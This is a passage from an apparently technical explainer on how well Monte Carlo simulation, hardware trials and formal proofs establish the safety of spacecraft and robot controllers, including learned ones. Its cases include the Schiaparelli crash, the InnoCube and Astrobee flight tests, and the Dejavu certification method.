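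Some quantities are partly aleatory and partly epistemic. Gusts vary at random, for example, but engineers may not know their average strength. They can describe such a quantity with a *probability box*, or p-box, which is a set of possible distributions. A *distributional* p-box fixes the distribution's shape, such as a bell curve, and gives ranges for its mean and spread. A *free* p-box sets only upper and lower limits on the cumulative probability at each value, and allows any shape between them.

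Engineers can estimate the range of failure probabilities with two nested loops. The outer loop sets values for the epistemic uncertainties, and the inner loop runs an ordinary Monte Carlo campaign with those values fixed. The lowest and highest failure probabilities across these campaigns approximate the ends of the range.

NASA set a public test of such methods, based on the flight controller of a remotely piloted, scaled-down twin-jet aircraft. Crespo, Kenny and Giesy, in *The NASA Langley Multidisciplinary Uncertainty Quantification Challenge*, define 21 uncertain parameters: 4 aleatory, 4 epistemic and 13 mixed. The parameters cover reduced control effectiveness, communication delays and flight outside the normal range. Violating any of eight requirements on stability and handling counts as a failure. Each team could ask NASA for better information on four parameters of its choice.

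Patelli, Alvarez and colleagues, in *Uncertainty management in multidisciplinary design of critical safety systems*, calculated these ranges for the failure probability:

| Description of the mixed parameters | Before the extra information | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional p-boxes | 6.4% to 82% | 24% to 38% |
| Free p-boxes | 0% to 100% | 20% to 41% |

Before the extra information was available, nobody knew whether the controller was any good. Assuming a single distribution would have hidden this uncertainty by giving one precise-looking figure. Better knowledge of just four parameters showed that the controller would violate a requirement in at least a fifth of cases.

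The nested loops need a lot of computing. Patelli and colleagues tried about 50,000 combinations of epistemic values, with 1,000 random draws for each. This took about 80 hours on parallel computers and would have taken about 120 days on an ordinary dual-core computer. Even so, the outer loop may miss the worst combination, which makes the calculated range too narrow.

Crespo and colleagues warn that an uncertainty range that is too narrow can lead to the wrong decision, while one that is too wide can prevent any decision. *The NASA Langley UQ Challenge* (Crespo, 2016) reports a considerable spread in the results of the eleven expert groups that took part in the challenge. Crespo adds that analysts needn't apologise for a wide range if it reflects what they know. The problem is still open, and Agrell, Crespo and colleagues (2025) have set a new challenge on the same mixture of uncertainties.

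Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to neural networks. *Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) calculates upper and lower limits on the probabilities of a network's outputs when neither the input distributions nor the dependence between inputs is known exactly. The method covers one pass through the network, but the rocket's landing takes about 500, and the limits would probably widen with each one.

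### Model error

Reweighting, wider ranges and p-boxes all rely on the simulator to turn conditions into outcomes. If it does that wrongly, they inherit the mistake.

*SPiDR* (2025), which addresses the safety of controllers trained in randomised simulators, derives a limit on the gap between simulated and real motion at each step:

gap ≤ C₁v + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n

Here v measures how much the randomised simulators disagree, n is the number of samples, and the C's are constants. The last two terms shrink as n grows, but the mismatch ε between the simulators and reality does not. Disagreement among the simulators can indicate a problem, but they may agree closely and all be wrong if they leave out the same physics.

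*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) reaches a similar result for simulators fitted to recorded data. If no setting of the simulator reproduces the real system, the bound on how much performance the learned controller loses still includes a penalty term for the total variation distance between simulated and real motion.

Small errors can also build up over a flight. Suppose that at each frame the simulated and real distributions of the rocket's next state differ by a total variation distance of 0.01%. Over the 1,560 frames of a typical landing, the simulated and real success probabilities could differ by up to 14 percentage points. The true difference is usually smaller because feedback corrects many small errors, but the simulator's accuracy alone would guarantee a similar real success rate only if the error per frame were even smaller.

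### The Schiaparelli crash

Schiaparelli, a lander that the European Space Agency (ESA) sent to Mars to prepare for a later rover mission, crashed on 19 October 2016. Its controller was conventional, but its engineers had relied on Monte Carlo simulation to verify the landing, so the case tests the method. *EXOMARS 2016*, by ESA's inspector general, Tolker-Nielsen (2017), reports the inquiry's findings.

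The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, three minutes after the lander entered the atmosphere, and set the lander swinging about 2.5 times per second. The inertial measurement unit, which measures rotation, reached the top of its range and set a saturation flag. While the flag was set, the navigation software treated the lander as turning steadily at the sensor's maximum rate, although it was swinging back and forth. Adding up this false rotation gave an orientation that was wrong by about 165°, or nearly upside down.

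The swinging soon died away and the lander descended normally. Its radar then switched on and correctly measured the distance to the ground, which the software converted into an altitude:

altitude = measured distance × cos(estimated angle from the vertical)

The cosine of 165° is −0.97, so the calculated altitude was below ground level. The software detected that the radar and the inertial sensor disagreed, but after five seconds it used the radar anyway because landing without it was impossible. The engineers had planned for a faulty radar but not for a wrong orientation, and the software never checked whether a negative altitude made sense.

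It therefore released the parachute and started the thrusters. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, the thrusters fired for 3 seconds instead of 30. The lander fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground at roughly 540 km/h.

Before the flight, engineers had only one simulator for checking the whole descent, and they used its Monte Carlo results to set the design margins. The simulator's parachute model left out sideways movement and area oscillations, the rapid changes in a parachute's open area as it inflates at supersonic speed. No number of rollouts could have produced these effects, so a learned controller trained in that simulator would not have been trained on them either.

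After the crash, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) ran Monte Carlo simulations with its own, more detailed parachute model. In a substantial number of them, the lander rotated too fast for the sensor. The inquiry found that oscillations in the parachute's area alone could explain the high rates, and that such rates were to be expected because NASA had seen similar parachute behaviour in wind tunnels and in flight.

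Even in the flawed simulator, one Monte Carlo case run before the flight showed that the lander could rotate at more than 150° per second. The engineers did not investigate how much worse that case could get if the most influential parameters all took unfavourable values. They allowed too little margin above it and never treated saturation as a danger.

Tolker-Nielsen writes that if one model is not representative enough, the Monte Carlo results "become meaningless". This is true of every result that depends on the faulty model, including the success rate for the landing. It is a little too strong as a general rule, since an error in the parachute model need not invalidate the results for the earlier part of the descent.

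The inquiry called for worst-case analysis alongside Monte Carlo simulation. In this analysis, engineers vary each parameter by a fixed amount, measure the effect on the rotation rate, and work out the worst value to expect in flight. They then simulate the worst values together and look for any influence they have left out. Engineers examine rare combinations as closely as common ones.

Worst-case analysis can still fail if it uses the same faulty model. For the next mission, the inquiry therefore also recommended a much cruder parachute model, an oscillating force whose strength and direction the engineers could change. They could use it to test violent swings without having to model their cause. The inquiry suggested asking JPL to check the detailed model as well.

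Yet the inquiry named the saturation flag, not the parachute model, as the fundamental cause. The flag stayed on far longer than the 15 milliseconds the engineers expected. Even at 150° per second, the lander would turn only about 2° in 15 milliseconds. If the flag had lasted only that long, Schiaparelli would probably have landed safely, and the error in the parachute model would probably have gone unnoticed.

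Nobody measured the flag's duration when the sensor was delivered, or later tested the sensor at saturation. The test bench could not feed simulated rotation into the sensor, so it could not reveal the problem. The main contractor, not the sensor's supplier, wrote the sensor model for the simulations. If that model also used a 15-millisecond flag, as seems likely, the simulated lander would not have crashed even with a perfect parachute model. Both Monte Carlo and worst-case runs would have shown the sensor saturating for an instant and the lander then landing safely. That might have prompted someone to investigate saturation, but only a test of the real sensor could have shown how long the flag lasted.

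## How well does success in simulation predict success on hardware?

The most direct way to check a simulated success rate is to run the same controller on the real vehicle, but there is very little such evidence for learned controllers in space. In 2025, one team used a neural network to turn a small satellite, and another used one to fly a robot inside the International Space Station. Both teams had trained their networks entirely in simulation. The networks worked on the hardware, though not exactly as the simulations predicted.

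### A satellite with unreliable wheels

InnoCube is a 4.2 kg research satellite that turns with three reaction wheels, which are motor-driven flywheels mounted at right angles. When a wheel speeds up in one direction, the satellite rotates in the other. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that sets the torque of each wheel once per second. On 30 October 2025, the network brought the satellite to within 1° of its target on all three axes in 114 seconds and held it there for the remaining four and a half minutes of the test. Onboard safety limits kept the wheels below a tenth of the top speed allowed in training.

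In training, the researchers varied the satellite's moment of inertia (its resistance to being turned) by up to 15% on each axis. They also varied its orbit and sensor noise. The controller version that flew in December was trained further, with varied starting rotation and larger errors in cancelling the satellite's own magnetism. The final inertia estimate, which used flight data, was within 2.5% of the design value, so the real inertia was probably near the middle of the training range and the flights did little to test the edges of that range.

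The wheels were a harder test because they misbehaved in ways that the simulator did not include:

- After power-up, each wheel ignored commands for a random time of up to about 20 seconds.
- The measured speed of a wheel sometimes jumped by more than 150 revolutions per minute when the wheel itself had not changed speed.
- Near zero speed, a wheel could stop responding for several seconds.

Djebko and colleagues could have corrected this model error in the simulator after seeing the flight data, but chose not to because they wanted to test in flight how the network performed without preparation for it.

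In December the researchers ran one session of seven turns, mostly repeats of the same 120° turn, and one of six turns from different attitudes. A turn counted as settled once the error on every axis had stayed below 1° for 15 seconds. The network settled every time. After settling, its average error was at most about 0.2° on any axis, and its largest momentary error was 0.91°. The researchers also simulated the same 13 turns from the same starting attitudes and rotation rates, and ran both sessions in orbit with the satellite's conventional controller.

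| | Network, simulated | Network, in orbit | Conventional controller, in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled within 1°, session of seven | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Settled within 1°, session of six | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Average settling time, session of seven | 34 s | 66 s | Not all settled |
| Average settling time, session of six | 50 s | 87 s | Not all settled |
| Settled within 60 s, all 13 turns | 12 | 4 | 0 |

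The simulation predicted the final accuracy well but the settling time badly. If success had meant settling within a minute, the success rate would have been 92% in simulation and 31% in orbit. Djebko and colleagues judge the network by its final accuracy, partly because the initial movement depends on wheel faults and timing that are hard to reproduce.

The conventional controller settled within 1° in five turns, but later drifted out again in three of them. It settled in every turn only when Djebko and colleagues relaxed the limit to 1.8° in one session and 2° in the other. The comparison favours the network, however, because engineers had hand-tuned the conventional controller for a mission whose strictest pointing requirement was 17°, whereas the 1° limit came from the network's own reward. Djebko and colleagues present the conventional results only as a reference, and note that the network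 gave the wheels more aggressive commands.

The pointing errors are also calculated from the satellite's own gyroscope readings. InnoCube has no star tracker to measure its absolute attitude accurately, so the software estimates attitude by adding up the measured rotation from an assumed starting point. The network uses the same estimate to steer, so slow gyroscope drift would turn the satellite away from its target without showing up in the reported errors.

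### A robot inside the space station

Astrobee is a cube-shaped robot, about 30 cm wide, that moves through the International Space Station with electric fans. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports that a learned controller flew Astrobee on 27 May 2025, five months before InnoCube's first test. *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper by the same US Naval Research Laboratory team, describes the training and the simulated results.

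The team did not know whether the robot would be carrying a payload during the flight, so they varied its mass in training. Training began with a fixed mass of 9.1 kg and a target half a metre away, and became harder over 22 levels. By the last level, the mass varied by 1.5 kg either way and each coordinate of the target by 1.5 m.

They then tested the network on 10,000 simulated robots for each of ten random seeds. A robot succeeded if it came within 10 cm and 20° of its target, the same tolerances Astrobee's standard controller uses. The success rate was 92.0% at the normal mass, 91.9% when the mass varied by up to 2 kg, and 89.2% when it ranged from almost zero to double the normal value. Another network, which never flew, was trained with much larger variations in mass and had success rates between 92% and 95% on the same tests.

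The team compared the network with the standard controller in a second simulator, which runs the robot's real flight software. The task was undocking, a straight move of half a metre. The standard controller moved more smoothly, and its path changed less than the network's when the robot was 2 kg lighter. With 7 kg removed, the two performed about equally well.

The first hardware tests were on the ground, where an Astrobee robot floated on air bearings over a granite table that allowed movement in only two directions and rotation about one axis. The robot undocked successfully both with and without a robotic arm attached. This is the only hardware evidence about different masses. On the space station, where the robot could move and turn freely, it undocked, rotated, moved to new positions and docked again under the network's control. When undocking, it stopped short of the half-metre target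 but within the tolerance.

Stewart and colleagues believe their other simulated results would also have held up on the station if there had been time to test them. The flight only weakly supports this, and they don't report how many attempts the robot made or what share succeeded. Suppose it tried each of the four kinds of manoeuvre once and succeeded every time. A network with a 92% chance of success per manoeuvre would do that 72% of the time, but one with an 80% chance would still do it 41% of the time.

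### What a few good flights can show

A single successful flight shows that a controller can work on real hardware. It rules out mistakes that would make every flight fail, such as a reversed sign in the wheel commands, which simulation would miss if the simulator had the same mistake. InnoCube's flights also show that the network can recover from wheel faults that nobody simulated.

A few flights can also reveal a large difference between controllers. The network settled in all 13 of its turns, and the conventional controller settled in 5 of 13. If both had been equally likely to settle, the probability that all eight failures would occur with the conventional controller would have been less than one in a thousand.

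The 13 turns provide much less evidence about reliability. With no failures in 13 turns, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is about 21%, and this bound assumes the turns were independent. They came from two 15-minute sessions on one satellite, and most of one session repeated a single turn, so they probably provide less information than 13 independent trials would.

More turns would lower the upper limit on the failure probability, and satellite turns are easier to repeat than rocket landings. Showing that the failure probability is below 1% takes 299 successes in a row, or 43 sessions of seven turns. But even 299 turns on InnoCube would test only one satellite, with one inertia and one set of wheels. They would measure how reliably the network turns that satellite, not how it would perform across the 15% range of inertias used in training.

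### Correcting many simulations with a few real trials

*Prediction-powered inference* combines a large number of simulations with a small number of real trials. The tester picks some conditions at random, runs a real trial in each, and simulates those same conditions. The average difference between the real and simulated results then corrects the success rate from a much larger simulated campaign:

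estimate = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N)/N + [(Y₁ − g₁) + (Y₂ − g₂) + … + (Yₙ − gₙ)]/n

Here the f's are the results of the N simulations in the large campaign, the Y's are the results of the n real trials, and the g's are the simulated results for the same n conditions.

Suppose a controller succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulations. In 40 matched trials, it succeeds 80% of the time on hardware and 88% of the time in simulation. (Each matched condition can be simulated several times and averaged, so the simulated figure need not be a whole number of successes.) The simulator was 8 percentage points too optimistic in the matched trials, so the estimate is

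0.90 + (0.80 − 0.88) = 0.82

or 82%. The f's and the g's have the same average in the long run, because both come from the same simulator and the same distribution of conditions. They cancel, which leaves the real success probability however biased the simulator is.

The standard error of the estimate is

√(Var(Y − g)/n + Var(f)/N)

The 40 real trials alone would have a standard error of 6.3 points. If the differences between real and simulated results have a standard deviation of 0.25, the combined estimate has a standard error of 4.1 points, about as precise as 97 real trials alone. Running a million simulations instead of 1,000 would only reduce it to 4.0, because most of the remaining error comes from having only 40 real trials. If the simulator is poor at predicting which trials succeed, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.45, the standard error rises to 7.2 points, and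 the tester would do better to ignore the simulations.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied this method to a robot arm that picks up and places objects. They replaced the standard error with an interval that is valid for any number of trials and, like the one in N-SCORE, is based on betting. They had about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a photograph. For each real starting position, they ran 20 simulations with the object moved slightly and averaged the scores, because a tiny shift can decide whether the robot's grip holds. Grasping the object without placing it correctly earned partial credit.

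The tests covered two learned controllers. The first had learned from 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate and had to handle other objects. The second was π₀, a general-purpose robot model further trained on seven objects. Each test used 60 matched trials and up to 700 extra simulations for the tomato controller or about 2,100 for π₀.

| Test | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of the differences | Real trials saved |
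|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato controller | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π₀, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

For the tomato controller, the simulations reduced the width of the 90% confidence interval from 18.7 to 16 percentage points. This is a useful but modest improvement, given that there were more than ten times as many simulations as real trials.

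### When simulation does not help

A simulator can get the success rate roughly right and still not help correct it, as the last row of the table shows. The robot scored 98.3% on hardware and 93.2% in simulation. It almost always succeeded on hardware, so the real scores hardly varied, and the simulated scores didn't predict the few trials that went badly. Subtracting the simulated scores therefore only added noise.

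This is a problem when using the method in a safety claim, because a controller good enough to fly should succeed nearly every time. If all 40 matched trials succeed both in simulation and on hardware, the zero-failure formula shows that the hardware could still fail where the simulation succeeds in 7% of conditions. Running more simulations without matching hardware trials would not lower that figure.

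InnoCube's 13 turns are also matched trials, since Djebko and colleagues simulated each one. On average, a turn took 34 seconds longer in orbit than in simulation. Judging by this small sample, adding 34 seconds to the average settling time from a larger simulated campaign would estimate the average in orbit no more precisely than the 13 orbital times alone. The differences between orbit and simulation have a standard deviation of 27 seconds, slightly more than the 26 seconds for the orbital times. The turn that took longest in simulation, at 96 seconds, took 78 seconds in orbit.

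The method also requires the real and simulated conditions to come from the same distribution, which Badithela and colleagues could only approximate. Their extra simulations used objects from a public library, after they removed types with no real counterpart. In the test with four starting positions, π₀ scored 82.0% in simulation on models of the real objects and 77.2% on the library objects. The gap may be due to chance, but if the library objects really were harder, the corrected estimate would be almost five points too low, and the confidence interval would not account for that error.

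### Bounding the gap between two models

Prediction-powered inference corrects the result of a test. A *simulation-gap function* instead limits how wrong a model can be at each time step, so that engineers can allow for the error when they design the controller. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, compare a simple set of equations with a detailed simulator that includes random effects. For every state x and command u, the gap function γ satisfies

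|average next state in the simulator − next state from the equations| ≤ γ(x, u)

with a separate function for each coordinate of the state. They find γ in four steps:

1. Choose sample states close enough together that every possible state is near one of them.
2. Run the simulator many times for each sample state and each possible command, and average the results.
3. Fit the lowest function that lies above all the observed differences.
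4. Add a margin for states between the samples and another for the error in the averages.

The margins assume that the random variation has a known limit and that the next state does not change too quickly as the present state changes. The researchers estimated both from data. They then used a conventional design method, not reinforcement learning, to design a controller for the simple equations. The controller still met its goal if the equations were wrong by as much as γ at every step.

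The researchers tested their method on a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. A controller based on their earlier gap function, which ignored randomness in the simulator, collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs from one starting point. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs. The method also guarantees, with 95.95% confidence, that the robot's average path reaches the target and avoids the obstacles.

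The average path can be clear of obstacles even if half the runs pass one metre to its left and hit something. For individual runs from that one starting point, the collision count is more informative than the guarantee, because no collisions in 1,000 runs limits the collision probability to about 0.3%. On a simulated pendulum, the new controller also kept the average motion within its limits, with 93.8% confidence, which the old one had failed to do.

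The main limitation is that neither model is the real robot. The guarantee carries over to hardware only if the detailed simulator is accurate, which is usually in doubt. Sangeerth and colleagues plan to measure the gap from real data. They repeated each combination of state and command 1,000 times in the simulator, which would be very slow on a real robot and impossible for a landing rocket.

### Certifying a new controller from an old one's flights

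Flight data from a safe controller already in service can help test a replacement before it flies. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) does this with importance weights that correct for the controller's choices rather than the weather.

Suppose an old controller brakes hard on 20% of its flights and gently on the rest. A limit is exceeded on 10% of the flights with hard braking and 1% of those with gentle braking, or 2.8% overall. A new controller would brake hard on 40% of flights. Each old flight with hard braking therefore counts as 0.4/0.2 = 2 flights, and each one with gentle braking as 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The weighted rate is

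0.2 × 2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.75 × 1% = 4.6%

which is the rate at which the new controller would exceed the limit. No simulator enters this calculation.

Real controllers make many decisions, so the weights multiply from step to step. Unsafe behaviour adds a penalty, such as 1 for every time step above a speed limit. A controller counts as safe if its expected total penalty, with later penalties counting slightly less, stays below a chosen maximum. The method, called Dejavu, uses the weighted flights to calculate an upper bound on the new controller's expected total penalty, and approves the controller once that bound falls below the maximum. As with N-SCORE, the tester can check the result after every batch of flights.

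A team that keeps improving its controller will run many such tests, and a fixed 5% risk in each would add up. Dejavu starts from a total risk α and divides it into shares that never add up to more than α:

α/2 + α/6 + α/12 + α/20 + … = α

In their experiments, Tangri and Calliess set α to 7.5% and allowed another 2.5% for the chance that the starting controller was unsafe. The probability of ever deploying an unsafe controller was then at most 10%, however many updates followed. After an approval, the risk assigned to that test passes to later tests, and after a refusal, the flight data can be reused for the next candidate.

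The guarantee holds for a simulator of any quality, because the simulator only produces candidates. A bad simulator produces candidates that fail the test or need more flight data to pass. But the guarantee does depend on several other assumptions:

- The starting controller is safe.
- Nobody used the current controller's flight data to train or choose the candidate.
- The flights are independent, and the vehicle and its surroundings do not change over time.
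- The cost per step and the importance weights have known upper limits.

The weights have a limit only if the old controller has some chance of choosing any action the new one might take. Trained control networks are typically deterministic, so their flights don't show what a different command would have done in the same situation. An operator would have to add some randomness to the controller in service. The new controller must also behave much like the old one, or a few flights will receive nearly all the weight. Dejavu reduces any weight above the assumed limit to that limit, which can make the new controller look safer than it is.

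Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three benchmarks: a running robot with a speed limit, a robot that has to avoid hazards, and a small grid of partly icy squares. The "real" environment in each was a second simulation, and the training simulator was deliberately too optimistic. Over 20 repetitions, Dejavu stayed within its permitted risk on all three. It earned more reward than SPiDR, which was also safe but needed its penalty tuned for each environment, and more than an older certification method that hardly ever approved a change. A method that kept training directly in the "real" environment earned the most reward but often deployed controllers that broke the cost limit.

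Nobody has yet shown that this works on hardware, and the amount of data it needs is a serious obstacle. The two robot benchmarks allowed 10 million time steps of "real" data. InnoCube's controller acts once per second, so collecting that much would take about 116 days of continuous manoeuvring. Chowdhury and Joshi's rocket controller acts about 500 times per landing, so it would need about 20,000 landings, and a controller that was already safe would have to fly all of them.

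## What else is needed before a controller can be called safe?

Flight controls on a passenger aircraft must be far more reliable than any learned controller has been shown to be. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives a typical requirement of one failure per billion flight hours. Chowdhury and Joshi's 100,000 simulated landings, at about 26 seconds each, total roughly 720 hours.

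### One failure in a billion hours

If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of T hours without one is e^(−λT). By the rule of three, with hours in place of rollouts, it takes about 3/λ hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ. For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, that is 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

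Butler and Finelli argued from similar arithmetic in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing can't establish such rates. Their example is a system that is allowed to fail on one ten-hour mission in a billion, or once in 10 billion hours. The average wait for a single failure would be 1.14 million years with one copy on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies.

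Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year. If a tester starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, then after T hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another S hours is T/(T + S). A system that has run for 10,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of surviving 10,000 more, but only about one chance in 100,000 of surviving a billion more. The tester needs evidence from outside the test to claim higher reliability.

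Fixing each fault and extrapolating the improvement can still require an impractical amount of testing. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from six experimental programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes in all, and finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood adds that any fix may introduce a new fault, so the cautious course is to treat a repaired program, like a retrained network, as a new one.

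Redundancy is another possible shortcut. If two controllers each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if 1% of one controller's failures also affect the other, both fail together once in 10 million hours. Butler and Finelli point out that no feasible experiment can show independence at this level. Two networks trained in the same simulator could easily share a weakness. In its *Machine learning handbook* (2024), the European space standards body ECSS advises against mitigating ML with more ML.

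### Is simulation cheap enough?

Testing in simulation can be much faster than testing in the real world. At 1,000 times real speed on 10,000 machines, 3 billion simulated hours take 300 hours, or less than two weeks.

Butler and Finelli expected little from faster-than-real-time testing, because a flight control program handles ten or more inputs per second, real-time programs tend to use all the computing power available, and checking each answer takes more time. This objection is weaker for a small network on modern hardware. Djebko and colleagues report that the network that turned the InnoCube satellite needs about 38 milliseconds for each decision and makes one decision per second, so the satellite's own 40 MHz processor could run it 26 times faster than real time. The vehicle model may be the slower part. The X-33 simulation ran at roughly real time, and at that rate 10,000 machines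 would need 34 years to finish the testing.

The more serious problem is that 3 billion simulated hours measure the failure rate in the simulator. Suppose engineers are 99.9% sure that their simulator omits nothing important, and that an important omission would cause one failure in 10,000 hours. The expected failure rate from this doubt alone is

0.001 × 0.0001 = 0.0000001 per hour

or one in 10 million hours, a hundred times the limit. More simulated hours would not change it.

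Real flight can reduce the doubt, but only about omissions that cause failures fairly often. If the omission existed, the chance of flying 100,000 hours without a failure would be e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, so a clean record would practically rule it out. An omission that caused one failure in a million hours would have a 90% chance of causing none during the same test. Even a 0.1% chance that such an omission exists, which was the engineers' original doubt, would use up the entire allowance of one failure in a billion hours.

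Many controllers face much looser requirements. The protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, could fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands, which takes about 3,000 tests without a failure to show. NASA's limit of 0.135% for launch vehicles is similar. For a rocket landing, engineers can easily run enough rollouts, and the main obstacle is the accuracy of the simulator.

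### Where counting works

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers should measure software reliability where they can, because a made-up figure can misdirect their effort. Suppose an accident happens if part C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup B both fail. C fails once in 100,000 uses and B once in 100. Analysts commonly give the program an implausibly low failure rate, which makes C look like the main danger. But if tests can only support a failure rate of one in 100 for the program, the program and backup will both fail once in 10,000 uses. That is ten times as often as C fails, so the engineers should work on preventing the joint failure first. An estimate within a factor of ten would be enough for this decision.

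Showing with 99% confidence that a program fails at most once in a million uses takes 4.61 million tests without a failure. Ashmore's automated test system ran 320 tests per second on each processor core, so one core would finish in about four hours. The test inputs must resemble those in service, the test computer must behave like the real one, and the tester needs an automatic way to recognise wrong answers. If the requirement is instead at most one failure per million hours, the same calculation gives 4.61 million hours of testing, which Ashmore considers barely plausible.

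Some programs are small enough to test on every possible input. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags has 2²⁷, or about 134 million, possible inputs. At Ashmore's testing speed, 32 cores could try them all in under four hours. The rocket's network takes 29 measurements, which at 8 bits each would have 2²³² combinations, too many to test. But a monitor that only checks whether a few readings are within limits might be small enough. Ashmore suggests testing such a monitor on every input that should trigger it, if there are only a few million.

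### Proofs about a model

*Worst-case analysis* covers a whole set of conditions at once and assigns no probabilities to them. A common form uses a *Lyapunov function*, a measure of error that shrinks at every step whatever the uncertain quantities are. Suppose a position error x is multiplied at each step by an unknown factor a between −0.9 and 0.9. Taking V = x² gives

V(next) = a²V ≤ 0.81V

so the error dies away for every allowed value of a, even if a changes at every step. This one line covers infinitely many rollouts.

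Engineers use *mu-analysis* to look for the smallest combination of parameter errors that makes a linear model of the control loop unstable, which random testing could easily miss. They scale the errors so that 1 is the edge of the assumed ranges, and the analysis returns a number μ. If μ is at most 0.8, no combination within 1/0.8 = 1.25 times the ranges destabilises the model. But the result covers only the linear model, which leaves out effects such as an actuator reaching its limit.

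European engineers have used methods of this kind for launchers and for the ATV, a cargo spacecraft that supplied the space station. *Measures and LMI for space launcher robust control validation* (Henrion, Ganet-Schoeller and Bennani, 2018) presents a method meant to include more of the nonlinear behaviour. It describes all the paths a launcher might take by how much time the launcher spends in each region of its state space. The search for the worst path then becomes a sequence of convex optimisation problems, which computers can solve reliably and which give successively tighter limits on the worst case.

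The method was tested on the attitude control of a launcher's upper stage. With three axes of rotation and one starting state, the first problem gave no limit on the accumulated roll-rate error, and the second gave a limit of 0.0075. The third and fourth both gave about 0.0029, but the third took 24 seconds to solve and the fourth took 44 minutes. An ordinary simulation would also give the error for a single starting state, so the method becomes useful only when it covers a range of states.

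Henrion and colleagues also analysed a one-axis version with a range of starting states, and reported that the controller always brought the launcher within the permitted error. But their published code includes only paths that end within that error, so it would return the same limit for a controller that sometimes missed. The model also omits a time delay and the pulsing of the thrusters. A proof about a controller needs to be checked as carefully as a test campaign, including for conditions it left out.

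The computing time grows quickly with the number of variables. Adding one variable, the launcher's uncertain inertia, increased it from 0.9 to 17.7 seconds on the fourth problem. By Henrion and colleagues' rough estimate, the work grows as d^(4n), where d is the level of detail and n the number of variables. Doubling d would multiply the work by 256 with two variables and by about a trillion with ten, although they find that the work grows much more slowly in practice. They warn that nobody has proved the solvers keep rounding errors under control.

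### Proofs about a network

*Reachability analysis* calculates a region that contains every state the vehicle could reach from a set of starting states. If that region contains no unsafe states, the model is safe. For a neural network, the analysis starts with a range for each measurement and calculates the range of possible outputs for each unit, layer by layer, until it reaches the commands.

These ranges are usually too wide. For example, a network with one input, x, between −1 and 1 might have two units that calculate max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Each unit can produce anything from 0 to 1, so simple interval arithmetic puts their sum between 0 and 2. The true maximum is 1, because at least one unit is always at zero. More careful methods track how the units depend on each other, but they take more computing.

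In a control loop, the excess builds up. If each decision widened the calculated region by an extra 1%, the region would be 145 times too wide after the rocket's 500 decisions. The analysis then could not rule out a crash even if every landing were safe. Dividing the starting region into smaller pieces reduces the excess in each calculation, but dividing each of twelve state variables into ten gives a trillion pieces.

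ECSS describes formal verification as difficult even for shallow networks and sometimes more demanding than training, and it recommends confirming the results with sampling. It also distinguishes limiting a network's outputs from showing that the whole control loop withstands disturbances. For example, a proof that a landing network never commands more than full thrust doesn't show that the lander will brake in time.

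### The final state as a polynomial

A less general calculation can cover a whole flight. *Certifying Guidance & Control Networks* (Origer, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) studies a network trained to land a spacecraft on the asteroid Psyche. The paper's example requirement is that the spacecraft arrives 1 km above the surface at no more than 15 m/s in at least 95% of cases, when its initial mass may be 5% higher or lower than expected.

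They replace the many rollouts with one formula, which they find in four steps:

1. Simulate the planned flight once, and calculate how the state at each moment changes with small errors at the start. They keep terms up to the eighth power of those errors.
2. Use these terms to express the time at which the spacecraft reaches 1 km as a polynomial in the starting errors, because a heavier spacecraft arrives at a different time.
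3. Substitute that time into the first result, which gives the arrival velocity as a polynomial in the starting errors.
4. Estimate how large the errors can be before the polynomial stops being reliable.

The mean and spread of the arrival velocity then follow from the distribution of the starting errors, without any random draws. When all masses between 335 and 370 kg are equally likely, the average velocity is about 10.5 m/s. Origer and colleagues assume that the velocities follow a bell curve and find that 98% of cases meet the limit.

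Assuming a bell curve probably makes this figure too low. Only the mass varies, and within fixed limits, so the speed has limits too. If the speed changed in proportion to the mass, the published spread would put the highest speed at about 13.9 m/s, and every case would pass. The random tests support this, since the network stayed within 15 m/s in all 10,000 draws of the mass, even though the errors ranged well beyond 5%.

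The reliable range in step 4 is an estimate, because an exact value would require infinitely many terms. It also applies to one starting error at a time, whereas real errors occur together. The networks had only about 2,500 parameters, but the number of uncertain quantities probably limits the method more. With seven uncertain quantities, a polynomial of degree eight has 6,435 terms, and with 29 it has about 39 million. Turbulence that changes at every frame would add more than a thousand quantities for a single landing. The method also needs smooth behaviour, so an engine that the network switches on and off would be hard to analyse.

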